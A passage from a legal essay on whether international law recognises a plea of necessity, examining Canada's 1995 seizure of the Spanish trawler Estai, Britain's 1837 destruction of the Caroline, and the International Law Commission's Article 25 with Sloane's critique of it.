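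Critics could also have argued that Canada helped to cause the emergency. Keiver suggests that it forced a vote on quotas that it knew the EU could not accept. Other members voted for those quotas too, so this seems a weak reason to deny the plea. Canada's record of managing its fisheries is a stronger reason. In its counter-memorial, Canada reported that nearly all the commercially important groundfish stocks entirely inside its zone had also declined rapidly. Foreign ships beyond the zone cannot explain most of that decline. For Greenland halibut itself, Canada had permitted a catch of 100,000 tonnes in its waters as recently as 1989. But the Spanish catch had grown from almost nothing since then, and Canada had cut its own limit to 6,500 tonnes by 1994. Canada's earlier mistakes therefore probably did not contribute enough to defeat the plea.

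Finally, Canada would have had to justify the warning shots. Yves Le Bouthillier, a Canadian law professor who set out the conditions for the plea of necessity in a newspaper article a week after the seizure, pointed out that many lawyers think the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Even if firing across a trawler's bows looks more like policing than an attack on Spain, a state needs legal authority over a ship to police it, and on the high seas that authority belonged to Spain.

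A plea of necessity would probably have failed because Canada had other ways to protect the stock. Keiver is also sceptical, calling the enforcement illegal under international law. He sees a clear difference between arresting foreign nationals on the high seas and destroying the Torrey Canyon after salvage had failed.

### Protests from Europe

On 9 March, before the chase was over, Spain's embassy delivered a communiqué condemning the "pursuit and harassment" of the Spanish ship. The next day Spain demanded the release of the ship and crew, the repeal of the Canadian law and the right to claim compensation. It argued mainly that only the flag State has authority over a ship on the high seas. It added that a "presumed concern to conserve fisheries" could not justify the arrest, because Canada had also violated the NAFO treaty.

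This is the nearest Spain came to rejecting a defence of necessity, but it was not a clear rejection, because Canada had not pleaded necessity and Spain did not discuss the conditions for it. It is still much stronger evidence of opposition than anything Liberia did after the bombing of the Torrey Canyon, and Spain's conduct cannot be treated as acquiescence.

The EU had already condemned Canada's threats on 6 March. After the arrest, European officials accused Canada of piracy, and Spain began requiring visas for Canadian visitors. The accusation mainly reflected European anger, because the arrest was not legally piracy, which is violence or theft at sea by private people for private ends.

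Britain and Ireland sympathised with Canada, which made it harder for the EU to respond with sanctions. Their fishermen had their own quarrels with the Spanish fleet, and the restrictions on Spain's access to European waters were due to end soon. But both countries could sympathise with Canada's aims without believing that it had a legal right to seize the ship. Similarly, the six NAFO members that voted for the quotas in February supported a limit on European fishing, but they did not vote for Canada to enforce it with patrol boats.

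### The agreement of April 1995

Canada and the EU reached a deal on 15 April and signed it on 20 April. According to Keiver, Canada and Spain had come within hours of a naval confrontation. The deal raised the EU's share for 1995 from 3,400 to 10,000 tonnes and cut Canada's from 16,300 to 10,000. In return, the EU agreed to much stricter controls, including an independent observer on every fishing ship, satellite tracking of about a third of the ships, and inspections in port. NAFO extended these controls to all its members in September.

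Canada dropped the charges, repaid the bail and the bond with interest, and returned the part of the catch it had confiscated. On 1 May it removed Spain and Portugal from the list of countries whose ships it could arrest. However, it kept the Act and did not admit that the seizure had been unlawful.

The deal does not show whether the seizure was lawful, because the two sides could reach it without agreeing on the law. Canada wanted better inspections, the EU wanted more fish, and neither wanted its navy to shoot at an ally. Spain can still argue that Canada gave back everything it had taken, as a State must do after an unlawful act, and Canada can argue that the EU accepted the controls Canada had wanted all along, which suggests that the danger to the fish was real.

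The settlement left the total catch at roughly 27,000 tonnes and mainly changed how it was shared, which confirms that Canada could have eased the threat by giving up some of its quota. Canada also lowered its estimate of how much the Spanish ships had already caught, to between 4,000 and 7,000 tonnes. Keiver explains that under Canada's original estimates, the ships would have had to stop fishing immediately. A government that believed the stock was close to extinction would probably not have made this concession. Still, the EU might not have agreed to strict controls if Canada had never seized a ship.

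### Spain's case at the ICJ

Spain had sued Canada at the ICJ on 28 March and did not withdraw the case after the deal. It asked the court to declare that the Canadian law had no effect against Spain and that the boarding of the Estai had violated international law. It also asked for compensation and an order barring Canada from repeating its actions. Canada replied that its reservation excluded the case from the court's jurisdiction, and the court agreed to consider that objection first.

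Spain argued that the reservation did not apply because the dispute was about Canada's claim to authority over the high seas, not about conservation. It also argued that the reservation covered only lawful measures, or only measures against stateless ships and their equivalents. In the hearings (International Court of Justice, 1998), its counsel stressed that Canadian statutes authorised force against foreign ships. Canada answered that the reservation would be useless if it covered only lawful acts, because the court would have to decide the whole case before knowing whether it had jurisdiction.

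In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)*, the International Court of Justice accepted Canada's objection to its jurisdiction on 4 December 1998, by 12 votes to 5. The court defined a conservation measure as one whose purpose is to conserve living resources, whether or not it is lawful. It also held that enforcing such a measure could naturally include boarding and seizing a fishing ship with minimal force. The seizure of the Estai therefore fell within Canada's reservation to the court's jurisdiction.

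In that reasoning, the court was interpreting the words of the reservation. It expressly said that its interpretation did not prejudge the legality of what Canada had done, although the reasoning could sound like approval of the seizure if taken out of context. The court also did not have to decide whether the agreement of April 1995 had ended the dispute.

The court therefore made no finding on the peril to the fish, the alternatives to seizure or the force used. The pleadings are evidence of what each government argued, and Spain's protest is evidence that it opposed the seizure. The judgment does not show whether a plea of necessity would have succeeded, because Canada did not make one and the court did not consider it. The International Law Commission nevertheless cited the case when it defended Article 25.

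### The owners' claim in Canada

The owners and the captain also sued the Canadian Government in the Federal Court of Canada. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, the judge discussed both the NAFO treaty and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The owners won about C$137,000 in total for three kinds of loss.

A Canadian court must apply a clear Act of Parliament even if the Act conflicts with international law, so the owners could not win simply by showing that Canada had infringed Spain's rights. The award therefore does not establish that Canada owed Spain compensation, or that a State must pay for property it seizes out of necessity. But it shows that a private owner may recover some of its losses even when the two governments have settled and the ICJ cannot hear the case.

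### The boarding rules of the Fish Stocks Agreement

While Canada and the EU were arguing over the Estai, governments in New York were negotiating a UN treaty on straddling stocks. Canada had campaigned for one since the early 1990s. They adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement in August 1995, and Tobin said the seizure had persuaded EU countries to accept the final draft. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dispute did show what could happen without clear rules.

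The treaty allows inspectors from one member State to board another member's fishing vessel in an area of the high seas that a regional organisation such as NAFO manages. If they find clear grounds to suspect an offence, they must secure the evidence and notify the flag State. The flag State then has three working days to respond. It must either investigate the case itself or authorise the inspecting State to do so.

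If the suspected offence is serious and the flag State does nothing, the inspectors may stay on board and, where appropriate, have the ship taken to port. Serious offences include fishing without a valid quota, using prohibited gear and hiding evidence. Even then, the flag State can take over the case at any time. Inspectors must not use force unless they need it for their own safety or because someone obstructs them. The inspecting State is liable for damage from unlawful or excessive action.

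Under these rules, Canadian inspectors could have boarded the Estai, and they might have been entitled to use some force after the crew threw away the ladders. If they had found serious offences on board, they would have had to notify Spain and wait. They could not have arrested the captain immediately, or tried him in Canada without Spain's permission. The main charge would also have been doubtful, because the EU had objected to NAFO's quota and so was not bound by it.

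States responded to this unilateral act by agreeing on a limited right for future cases, as they had with the Intervention Convention after the Torrey Canyon. This time they left the flag State in charge unless it fails to act. Governments were evidently much less willing to let a coastal State decide what happens to a working ship than to a wreck.

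## Britain's destruction of the Caroline on American soil in 1837

On the night of 29 December 1837, armed men from the British colony of Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River into New York State and destroyed the Caroline, a privately owned American steamboat. Unlike the Torrey Canyon, the sealing ships and the Estai, which were on the high seas, the Caroline was at an American wharf, so the raiders violated the territory of a State at peace with Britain.

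Britain and the United States argued about the raid for more than four years. They eventually agreed on a rule about when one State may enter another's territory without permission, though not on whether Britain had followed it. Lawyers still quote the rule, mostly when discussing self-defence, but the ILC cites the incident as a case of necessity.

### The rebellion and the raid

In early December 1837 William Lyon Mackenzie, a politician who wanted a more democratic colonial government, led an armed rising in Upper Canada. Government troops defeated it in less than an hour. Mackenzie and some followers fled to Navy Island in the Niagara River, where they proclaimed a republic. The island was Canadian territory, although Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found at least two writers who placed it on the American side. He points out that Britain's claim of self-defence would have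 been much weaker if the island had been American, because the rebels would not have been occupying British soil.

Most of the men on the island were American citizens, according to Green's *Docking the Caroline*. Sympathisers in New York sent them recruits, weapons and food, and hired the Caroline, a small 45-ton steamer, to carry these to the island. The British had stationed militia at Chippewa, on the Canadian shore, to stop the rebels from landing there.

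Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy led several boats of volunteers from Chippewa to capture the steamer Caroline. They expected to find it at Navy Island, but it was moored at Schlosser, on the New York side. Some historians have described Schlosser as a fort with guns, but Sir Francis Bond Head, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, reported that only a tavern stood there.

Lord Palmerston, the Foreign Secretary, gave the fullest British account in a letter of August 1841, which the U.S. Senate later printed. He wrote that the raiders met brief resistance, drove everyone ashore and began to tow the boat towards Canada. The current was too strong, so they checked that nobody was left on board, set the boat on fire and let it drift. In most popular accounts, the boat then went over Niagara Falls in flames, but Watt says it sank a mile or two upstream of the falls.

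Accounts of the casualties differ even more. The American minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, wrote that 33 people had been on board, including 23 who were not crew and could not get a room at the inn. He described an indiscriminate attack on unarmed people. Palmerston suspected that many of the 23 had come to join the rebels, and he doubted that the raiders had used guns, because they might have shot one another in the dark. American newspapers reported 22 deaths. Watt finds proof of only one, that of Amos Durfee, an American. Some of the raiders were wounded.

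### How Britain's defence changed

John Forsyth, the American Secretary of State, protested in January 1838. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied with a report from Head. Fox called the Caroline a pirate vessel and said that "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation" had justified its destruction. He added that violent men had overpowered the law on the New York side of the border, so the people of Upper Canada had to look after their own security.

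Piracy was a poor justification for destroying the Caroline. Any State may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but it may not enter another State's harbour on that ground. The men on Navy Island were also fighting for a political cause, however unlawfully, not robbing ships for private gain.

"Self-preservation" is closer to the plea of necessity but much looser. Sloane describes a State's natural right to preserve its own existence as a "once paramount axiom" of international law. The Caroline did not threaten the British Empire's existence, so Fox presumably meant that the colony and its people were in danger.

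In May 1838 Stevenson formally demanded redress, arguing that the British forces had faced no imminent danger. Officials in London drafted a refusal but did not send it, probably because they hoped the Americans would drop the matter. Britain took more than three years to reply.

By March 1841, Britain was putting more of the blame on the United States. That month Fox, on instructions from London, described the raid as "a justifiable employment of force" against rebels and American pirates. This time he stressed that these men had been "permitted to arm and organize themselves" on American territory. His letter appears in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, Whilst Secretary of State* (1848).

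Palmerston took this argument further in August. He complained that New York had done nothing effective to stop the raiders, who had broken into the state's weapons stores. In his view, New York had either knowingly let them arm or lost control of its border. He argued that in either case Britain did not owe that stretch of shore the respect due to neutral territory, and he refused to pay reparations.

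Palmerston left office within days. The new government sent Lord Ashburton to Washington to settle this and several larger disputes. His letter to Webster of 28 July 1842 was much more conciliatory. He accepted that States must respect one another's territory, but wrote that "a strong overpowering necessity" could suspend this duty for the shortest possible time and within the narrowest limits. He asked Webster to imagine a man standing on ground his victim has no right to enter and striking him with a long weapon, and asked how long the victim must wait for the authorities to help.

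These changes limit the incident's value as a precedent, because in 1841 the British argued that the United States was at fault. If they were right, Britain was overriding the rights of a State that had neglected its own duties, which is easier to justify than overriding those of an innocent State. Ashburton came closest to a justification that would also apply to an innocent State, since the landowner in his example has done nothing wrong. But somebody is still attacking the victim in that example. Ashburton did not claim that a State could enter foreign territory to deal with a fire or another danger that nobody was directing at it.

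### The arrest of Alexander McLeod

Britain might never have given a full defence of the raid if New York had not arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, in November 1840. Prosecutors charged him with murder and arson for taking part in it. Fox demanded his release, arguing that the raid had been a public act for which only the British Government could answer. Forsyth replied that no authorised person had officially told the United States this, and that the federal government had no power to take the case from New York.

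When a court granted McLeod bail, a crowd in Lockport aimed a cannon at his cell to stop him from leaving, and people at a public meeting persuaded Wells, the owner of the Caroline, to sue McLeod for damages. Palmerston told Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod, and warned that no British government could then prevent a war.

Daniel Webster, who became Secretary of State in March 1841, accepted Britain's main point that once a government has taken responsibility for an act of public force, foreign courts should not punish the individuals who carried it out. But New York's supreme court disagreed and sent McLeod for trial. In October a jury in Utica took twenty minutes to acquit him. Watt's evidence shows that McLeod had been five or six miles away during the raid. Congress later passed a law to prevent the same difficulty from recurring.

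The McLeod case therefore concerned who was legally responsible for the raid. Webster's concession did not help Britain justify the raid, and in the same letter he set out what Britain would have to prove.

### Webster's test and the settlement of 1842

In that letter, dated 24 April 1841, Webster wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, its forces must have done nothing "unreasonable or excessive", because the necessity that justified the act also limited it. He applied this to the raid in detail. Britain had to show that:

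- warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless;
- the raiders could not wait for daylight;
- they could not try to separate the innocent from the guilty;
- it would not have been enough to seize and hold the boat.

Webster said that the United States could not believe there had been such a necessity, but he did not rule out that an emergency could justify entering foreign territory. President John Tyler took the same position in a message to Congress that December, which the ILC quotes. He said that the United States could never concede such a power "except in a case of the most urgent and extreme necessity".

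On 27 July 1842 Webster sent Ashburton the key passage of his earlier letter. Ashburton replied the next day that they were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law" involved. He maintained that the facts satisfied Webster's conditions as fully as in any similar case in history. But he admitted that the raiders had violated American territory, which he called a most serious fact, and he regretted that Britain had not offered "some explanation and apology" at the time.

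Webster closed the matter on 6 August. He wrote that the two governments agreed on the principles and differed only on "whether the facts in the case" amounted to such a necessity. President Tyler would nevertheless stop pursuing the complaint about the violation of territory, because the raid had happened years earlier under another president, Britain had assured him that it meant no disrespect, and it now admitted that it had owed an apology.

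Ashburton's careful wording let both governments claim success. He apologised mainly for Britain's silence after the raid and never said that the raid was unjustified, but Webster could treat his words as the apology the United States had wanted since 1838.

The settlement apparently included no payment for the boat or for Durfee's death. Webster did not ask for money in his closing letter, and the introduction to his papers describes Ashburton's statement as "the proper reparation". The lack of payment does not establish that a State owes nothing for property it destroys out of necessity. The Americans may have been reluctant to demand payment for a boat that was supplying a rebellion in a friendly country, and they had more important business with Ashburton. Three days after the closing letter, Webster and Ashburton signed a treaty that settled the long dispute over the Maine border.

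Even so, the exchange is better evidence for some kind of emergency exception than anything in the other three incidents. The United States protested against the raid but accepted in writing that a sufficiently extreme necessity would have excused it. By contrast, Liberia did not comment on the bombing of its tanker, Britain avoided Russia's argument by agreeing to a ban on sealing, and Spain rejected Canada's authority altogether.

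### Whether the raid met the test

People disagreed from the beginning, often along national lines, about whether the raid was justified. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, quotes the English lawyer Robert Phillimore, who argued in 1842 that destroying the boat was self-defence because the rebels were firing on the Canadian shore day and night with American guns. It also quotes a late twentieth-century historian who thought the raid hardly met Webster's requirements.

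The British had good answers to some of Webster's points. The danger was real, because the rebels had already occupied British territory and every trip by the Caroline could make them stronger. The boat could also have carried them across to the Canadian mainland. Palmerston said the raiders had attacked at night to save lives, since the people on board would have prepared to fight if they had seen them coming. The raiders had also tried to seize the boat before they burned it.

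Britain could also argue that asking the American authorities for help was useless. McLeod later said that he had gone to Buffalo on 12 December and tried, evidently without success, to persuade the mayor to stop Mackenzie's activities there. But McLeod was a deputy sheriff acting on his own initiative, and the mayor of one town did not represent the United States. After the raid, President Martin Van Buren sent General Winfield Scott to the border to prevent further incursions into Canada. The federal government was therefore prepared to act, although perhaps not quickly enough to stop the Caroline that week.

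The Caroline's location is the biggest problem for Britain's claim of necessity. The boat could not supply Navy Island without entering Canadian waters, so the British could have waited for its next trip and attacked it there, without setting foot in New York. Drew originally planned to do more or less this, since he expected to find the boat at the island.

Drew discovered only on the way that the boat was on the American side, and Ashburton argued that he therefore had to decide at once, with "no moment for deliberation". The late discovery shows that the raiders did not set out to violate American territory, but not that they had to, since they could have gone back to Chippewa and tried again the next day. Palmerston replied that any delay would have let more supplies through. That is probably true, but one more night of supplies to a small island does not seem like an overwhelming danger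 to Upper Canada.

Britain had another way to stop the boat, so the raid probably failed Webster's test, and it would fail Article 25 for much the same reason. If the Caroline had been able to supply the rebels without leaving American waters, Britain would have had a much stronger case.

### Necessity or self-defence

The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that the incident, though often called self-defence, "really involved the plea of necessity". One good reason for this view is that the danger came from private individuals and the United States Government had not attacked Canada. Another is that Fox, Webster, Ashburton and lawyers whom the British Government consulted all wrote of necessity.

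Many other lawyers regard the exchange as the origin of the modern law of self-defence. In 1938 the British scholar Robert Jennings called it the *locus classicus* (standard authority) on the subject. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal quoted Webster's words when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Writers applied Webster's test again after the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001. Green observes that the correspondence uses "self-defence" more often than the alternatives.

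The wording of the time cannot settle this argument, because diplomats used "necessity", "self-defence" and "self-preservation" interchangeably. Webster's own phrase combines two of them. The label made little difference in 1842, since no treaty made self-defence lawful and other uses of force unlawful. The argument is really about which modern rule the incident supports, and that choice has large consequences.

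A State that faces leaking oil or a forest fire cannot rely on the Caroline case if the case is about self-defence. If it is about necessity, it would be the best example of a State entering another's territory to destroy a dangerous object, and much more relevant to a data centre whose owner and host State have attacked nobody.

However, a State that relies on the Caroline has a much stronger position under the UN Charter if it treats the incident as self-defence, because the Charter preserves a right of self-defence but does not mention necessity. Treating it as a case of necessity would give the State a broader rule, but one that the Charter may forbid.

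The facts suit the self-defence reading better than the ILC's brief comment implies. Armed men had occupied British territory and were shooting at the Canadian shore, and the boat was bringing them weapons. This is very different from a tanker running aground by accident. The main difficulty is that the attackers were a private group that the United States had not sent, and lawyers still disagree about whether a State can claim self-defence against such a group on another State's territory. If it cannot, the ILC's classification is more convincing.

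The same facts make the raid an odd precedent for *anticipatory* self-defence, which means using force before an attack has begun. The attack on Upper Canada had already begun, and the British wanted to prevent it from growing. The diplomats did not have to decide what a State may do while it is still at peace. Governments and scholars still often cite Webster's test for anticipatory self-defence, because a State that can see an attack coming may have to act immediately.

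### Whether the exchange made law

Green reviews several arguments that the correspondence did not create customary law. One is that Webster did not describe the law of his time. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and attacked the Danish fleet because it feared that Napoleon would use Denmark against it. In 1817 the United States occupied Amelia Island and invaded Florida, both then Spanish territory, and claimed self-defence. All of these acts would probably have failed Webster's test, so governments evidently allowed themselves more freedom than he allowed Britain.

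Jennings thought that Webster's correspondence with Britain turned self-defence from a political idea into a legal one, rather than restating existing law. The obvious objection is that two States cannot make law for all the others through an exchange of letters, as nineteenth-century lawyers would already have understood.

Later practice would be a better foundation, but it is uneven. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after an Italian national was assassinated. According to Green, the international body that handled the dispute held the occupation lawful without considering whether it was proportionate. Governments that regarded Webster's test as binding law should have found that conclusion very hard to accept.

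Some critics also say that Ashburton accepted the test only to end a quarrel. He clearly wanted to end it, and he gave up little by accepting a strict rule while insisting that Britain had met it. Green is right that this objection would apply to most legal claims by governments, since they usually have political reasons for making them. But it still affects how much weight the agreement deserves, because neither government had to give anything up under the test. The exchange therefore does not show that either would have followed it if that had required a real sacrifice.

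After examining what States have said and done since 1945, Green concludes that Webster's formula is not itself customary law today but is still a useful guide to the law of self-defence. This seems sensible. The same objections apply to using the incident as evidence of necessity, since that relies on the same letters between only two governments. The letters are still good evidence that in 1842 Britain and the United States both thought an emergency could excuse a brief violation of territory.

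### The ban on force since 1945

In 1837 international law did not generally forbid war, so Britain had to excuse its violation of American territory but did not have to justify using force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has banned the use of force since 1945, and the only two recognised exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and action authorised by the Security Council. The Caroline raid, in which armed men crossed a border, killed someone and burned a boat, was a use of force by any ordinary standard.

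This creates two obstacles for a plea of necessity. The plea cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so if the whole ban on force is peremptory, necessity cannot excuse even a small armed raid. If only part of the ban is peremptory, the Charter's purpose may still exclude the plea, because a government could otherwise avoid the strict conditions for self-defence by calling its attack a necessity.

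The ILC considered the first obstacle in 1980. It had no doubt that the ban on aggression was peremptory, but it thought that some limited incursions might infringe a State's territory without amounting to aggression. Its examples included:

- entering foreign territory to forestall an armed group that was preparing to attack;
- pursuing an armed band across the border to its base;
- rescuing people whom a hostile group was attacking or holding;
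- removing a source of trouble that threatened to spread across the frontier.

In each case, a grave and imminent danger came from foreign territory, and the other State had a duty to stop it but was unwilling or unable to. The incursion was short and limited to the means needed to remove the danger. The ILC referred to the Caroline as an old example of necessity in such a case.

However, the ILC left open whether the ban on lesser uses of force, such as these incursions, was also peremptory, and whether the Charter allowed a plea of necessity for them. It considered those questions to be for the bodies responsible for interpreting the Charter. The 1980 commentary therefore does not establish that necessity can justify small armed raids.

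By 2001 the ILC was, if anything, more cautious. It said that Article 25 was not meant to cover conduct already regulated by the rules on the use of force, and that the article did not settle whether States may intervene by force for humanitarian reasons without the Security Council's approval. It also warned that the Caroline dated from a time when the law on force "had a quite different basis". The ILC used the incident to show that the plea of necessity existed, while accepting that the law had changed for the kind of act Britain committed.

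States have seldom tested the point. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued Belgium at the ICJ over NATO's bombing campaign, and Belgium raised necessity as a fallback defence. As in the Estai case, the court later found that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the argument.

The ICJ's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case is less favourable to the acting State. After mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission. Britain defended this partly as self-protection. The court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it found Albania responsible for the explosions. Britain did not plead necessity in its modern form, and the mines had been there for some time, so the judgment does not settle whether necessity could excuse such an operation. But the sweep was easier to defend than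 the raid on the Caroline, because it was brief, removed a real danger and killed nobody.

### Whether the raid could be defended today

A government in Britain's position would now almost certainly claim self-defence. It would say that the rebels' occupation of Navy Island and their gunfire were an armed attack, and that the Caroline was part of it. Article 51 of the UN Charter would require it to report the raid to the Security Council.

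If the case arose today, the hardest question would be whether Britain could act on American territory against people whom the United States had not sent. Several States now say that they may use force against an armed group abroad if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop it. Palmerston's complaint about New York was an early version of this argument. Other States reject it, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice described the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as a right to respond to an armed attack by another State.

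Even if the modern government won that argument, it would still have to show that attacking the boat in New York was necessary and proportionate, as self-defence also requires. The option of stopping the Caroline in Canadian waters would count against the government here too, so the raid would at best be a doubtful case of self-defence.

A plea of necessity would be weaker still. The government would have to persuade a court that a small armed raid falls outside the peremptory ban and that the Charter does not exclude the plea. Even then, it would lose on the facts, because the raid was not the only way to stop the supplies.

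The legal problem would remain even if a stronger emergency removed the factual one. Suppose a foreign State could not control a dangerous object on its territory, nobody was using the object as a weapon, and destroying it was the only way to prevent a disaster abroad. Self-defence would not be available, because there would be no armed attack. If destroying the object required soldiers or bombs, the acting State's legal position would depend on the question that the ILC left open in 1980. If the State could stop the danger without using force, it would avoid that question, although it is disputed whether remotely disabling a server counts as force.

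## Whether the incidents show that necessity is established law

None of the four incidents ended with a court or tribunal accepting a plea of necessity. Any support they give the plea comes from what governments did and wrote, and lawyers disagree about how much to infer from that. The ILC inferred that States had accepted the plea in principle. Sloane argues that the ILC misread much of its evidence and that Article 25 was largely new when the ILC adopted it.

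International courts now treat necessity as part of customary law, so a State that raises the plea can expect judges to consider it. The incidents contributed little to that acceptance, and they are better evidence for an older, narrower plea than for the one in Article 25.

### How the ILC got from incidents to a rule

The Italian jurist Roberto Ago, who wrote the report behind the 1980 draft, divided the cases into two groups, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980). In some, the parties or the judges had found that a state of necessity existed. In the others, the plea had failed, but the parties or the judges had still recognised the principle.

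Sir Francis Vallat, the British member, said that in many disputes the two sides agreed that necessity could be a defence and disagreed only about whether it applied. He inferred that international law generally accepted the principle.

The ILC found several cases in which a state answered a plea of necessity by disputing the facts, and hardly any in which it rejected necessity as a justification. A state that disputes only the facts seems to concede the principle. Similarly, if a tenant says he broke down a door because of a fire, and the landlord replies only that there was no fire, the landlord seems to accept that a fire would have been a good reason. He would reject that reason if he said the tenant must pay whether or not there was a fire.

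A State that disputes only the facts has not necessarily accepted the rule. It may deny the facts simply because that is the quickest way to win, without deciding whether it would accept the plea if they were proved. An explicit statement that the State accepts the rule is much stronger evidence. Webster and Ashburton both accepted it explicitly over the Caroline. Russia did so in the dispute over the Ottoman debt, when it admitted that a treaty obligation may give way if performing it would endanger a State's very existence. Britain and Canada did not plead necessity over the Torrey Canyon and the Estai, so the affected States neither accepted nor rejected the plea.

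Ago also argued on practical grounds that if the ILC left necessity out of its articles, governments would still invoke it, since all legal systems recognise it, and there would be no agreed limits. This is a good reason to write a strict rule, but it does not show that States already followed one.

By the end of its work on the Articles on State responsibility, the International Law Commission (ILC) claimed "substantial authority" for the plea of necessity. It concluded more guardedly that, "on balance", State practice and judicial decisions supported the plea under very limited conditions. The project took 45 years, five special rapporteurs and 34 reports (Paddeu and Tams, 2022, *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*). James Crawford guided the ILC through the second reading between 1997 and 2001.

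### Herbert Jenner's advice to the British Crown

Some of the best early evidence comes from Herbert Jenner, a lawyer for the affected State. As advocate general, he advised the British Crown on two occasions when foreign governments had interfered with British property.

In 1829 Mexico, expecting a Spanish attack, stopped ships from leaving so that they could not carry information to the Spanish squadron, and it detained a British vessel, the Chichester. Britain objected, but Jenner thought that necessity allowed Mexico to hold the ship for a time. In his opinion, which Sloane quotes, he called self-preservation the "first and paramount duty of every Nation". He reasoned that the law of nations would therefore permit the measures it required, even if they infringed others' rights to some degree.

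In 1832 Portugal was fighting an insurgency and took British property to feed its troops, despite a treaty promise to respect such property. Its government claimed a right to do so "under the plea of necessity". Jenner advised that the treaty did not prevent Portugal from using means indispensable "to the safety, and even to the very existence of the State", but that the necessity had to be imminent and urgent.

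Jenner's advice carries weight because he was telling his own client that the other side might be right. A government defending its own conduct has an interest in finding an excuse for it, but Jenner had no such interest. Even Sloane thinks these opinions may have been the closest thing to a positive precedent for necessity before 1997.

Jenner's opinions were still legal advice to the British government, not positions that Britain announced to other States. Portugal also took goods on its own territory, and Mexico presumably held the Chichester in one of its own ports. A State has far more authority over foreign property on its own territory than on the high seas or in another country, so Jenner's advice does not extend easily to any of the four incidents. He also relied on Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss writer, who thought a State in need could take foreigners' ships and wagons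 but should pay for their use if it could.

### Sloane's case against the ILC

The ILC's task is both to codify existing law and to develop it. Sloane concludes that Article 25 is mostly development. He objects to judges and lawyers treating the article as a statement of what States had already accepted. He does not object to new rules as such, and he accepts that necessity may need rethinking.

Sloane thinks part of the problem is that the ILC mistook everyday language for legal argument. Officials often call things "necessary" without admitting a breach of the law or asking for an excuse, as when a finance minister says that a tax rise is necessary. Canada used the word about the Estai while maintaining that it had done nothing wrong, so it had nothing to excuse. Britain made no legal argument at all about the Torrey Canyon. When Russia's foreign minister did turn to legal categories, he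 points out, the minister chose force majeure and self-defence.

This criticism is convincing for the Estai and the Torrey Canyon. The ILC wrote only that necessity was "apparently an issue" in the Estai case. The criticism is less convincing for the Russian Fur Seals incident, because Sloane reads Russia's words as a defence of capturing the ships. They were about the decree of 1893, and as a defence of that decree they come much closer to a plea of necessity.

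#### Survival or any essential interest

Sloane's most important objection is about the kind of danger that can support the plea. Early writers such as Grotius and Vattel thought a State could not be expected to obey a rule if doing so would destroy the State. But Article 25 covers any "essential interest", which may be a coastline or a regional economy.

Sloane illustrates two possible defences with the old example of starving people in a lifeboat who kill one of their number to stay alive. The first is that the law does not bind people in such conditions, because nobody can expect them to die rather than break it. This defence works only when survival is at stake, but it does not require anyone to compare harms. The second is that one death is a lesser evil than several, so the law should approve of the choice. This defence could also cover lesser dangers, as long as the harm avoided is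 greater than the harm done. In Sloane's view, the old precedents rest on survival, while the ILC wrote a rule about lesser evils.

The cases on debt largely support him. The tribunal in the Ottoman case rejected the defence because the Empire's existence was not at risk. In the Greek debt case, the ILC relied on Belgium's concession about public services, but Greece's counsel finished by telling the court that "the very existence of the State is at stake".

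The old authorities, however, are looser than Sloane suggests. The Ottoman tribunal also asked whether payment would "seriously compromise" the Empire's internal and external situation, which is a lower standard than destruction. Jenner mentioned a State's safety as well as its existence. The Caroline could not have brought down the British Empire, yet both governments discussed the raid in terms of necessity. Sloane partly allows for this by describing the old threshold as a threat to a State's security and treating the actual size of the threat as a separate matter. The older practice therefore fits a standard of serious danger to the State better than one of literal survival. That standard is still narrower than Article 25, and oil on beaches or a shrinking halibut stock probably would not meet it.

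Ago answered the argument about survival by saying that the idea of a "right of self-preservation" was bad theory. In its 1980 commentary, the International Law Commission traced this idea to a nineteenth-century belief that States had fundamental rights that prevailed over all their other rights, and in 2001 it said that abuses of the idea had turned writers against necessity. Ago also said, at the June 1980 meeting, that members had agreed to exclude armed force from the plea, so they no longer needed to limit the plea to threats to a State's existence.

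These are reasons to prefer a wider rule with stricter conditions, but they are not evidence that States had adopted one. Ago's premise was also doubtful. At the same meeting he said that refusing the plea for every use of force short of aggression would go too far.

#### Weighing the interests of both sides

Article 25 bars a plea of necessity if the act would seriously impair an essential interest of the affected State. Sloane finds no such comparison of the States' interests in the incidents. Britain and the United States, for example, argued about how urgent the danger from the Caroline was, not about whether the safety of Upper Canada mattered more than the inviolability of American territory.

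Ago thought the comparison of interests was usually too obvious to need discussion. He said nobody had to ask whether Britain's interest in avoiding serious pollution outweighed the flag State's interest in keeping a wreck. This is a fair answer for the Torrey Canyon, but it would not help with the Caroline or the Estai, where the affected States had much more to lose.

This condition protects the affected State, so if the ILC invented it, it made the plea harder to use in that respect. Sloane is right that the condition is a sign of a different theory, but a government that could not satisfy Article 25 would gain nothing by proving that the condition was new.

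#### The ILC and the ICJ relying on each other

In 1997 the ICJ declared in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case that customary law recognised necessity. It cited only the ILC's draft as authority and did not examine what States had done or why. In 2001 the ILC used that judgment to support the final version of its article, and in 2004 the ICJ applied the article as custom. Sloane calls this "institutional circularity". Each body could cite the other, but the evidence was still the small collection of cases that Ago had put together.

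This is a serious weakness if the question is whether the rule existed before 1997. It matters less for the law today, because a statement by the ICJ affects how States and other tribunals behave, even if the Court gave poor reasons for it.

### What courts and tribunals have decided

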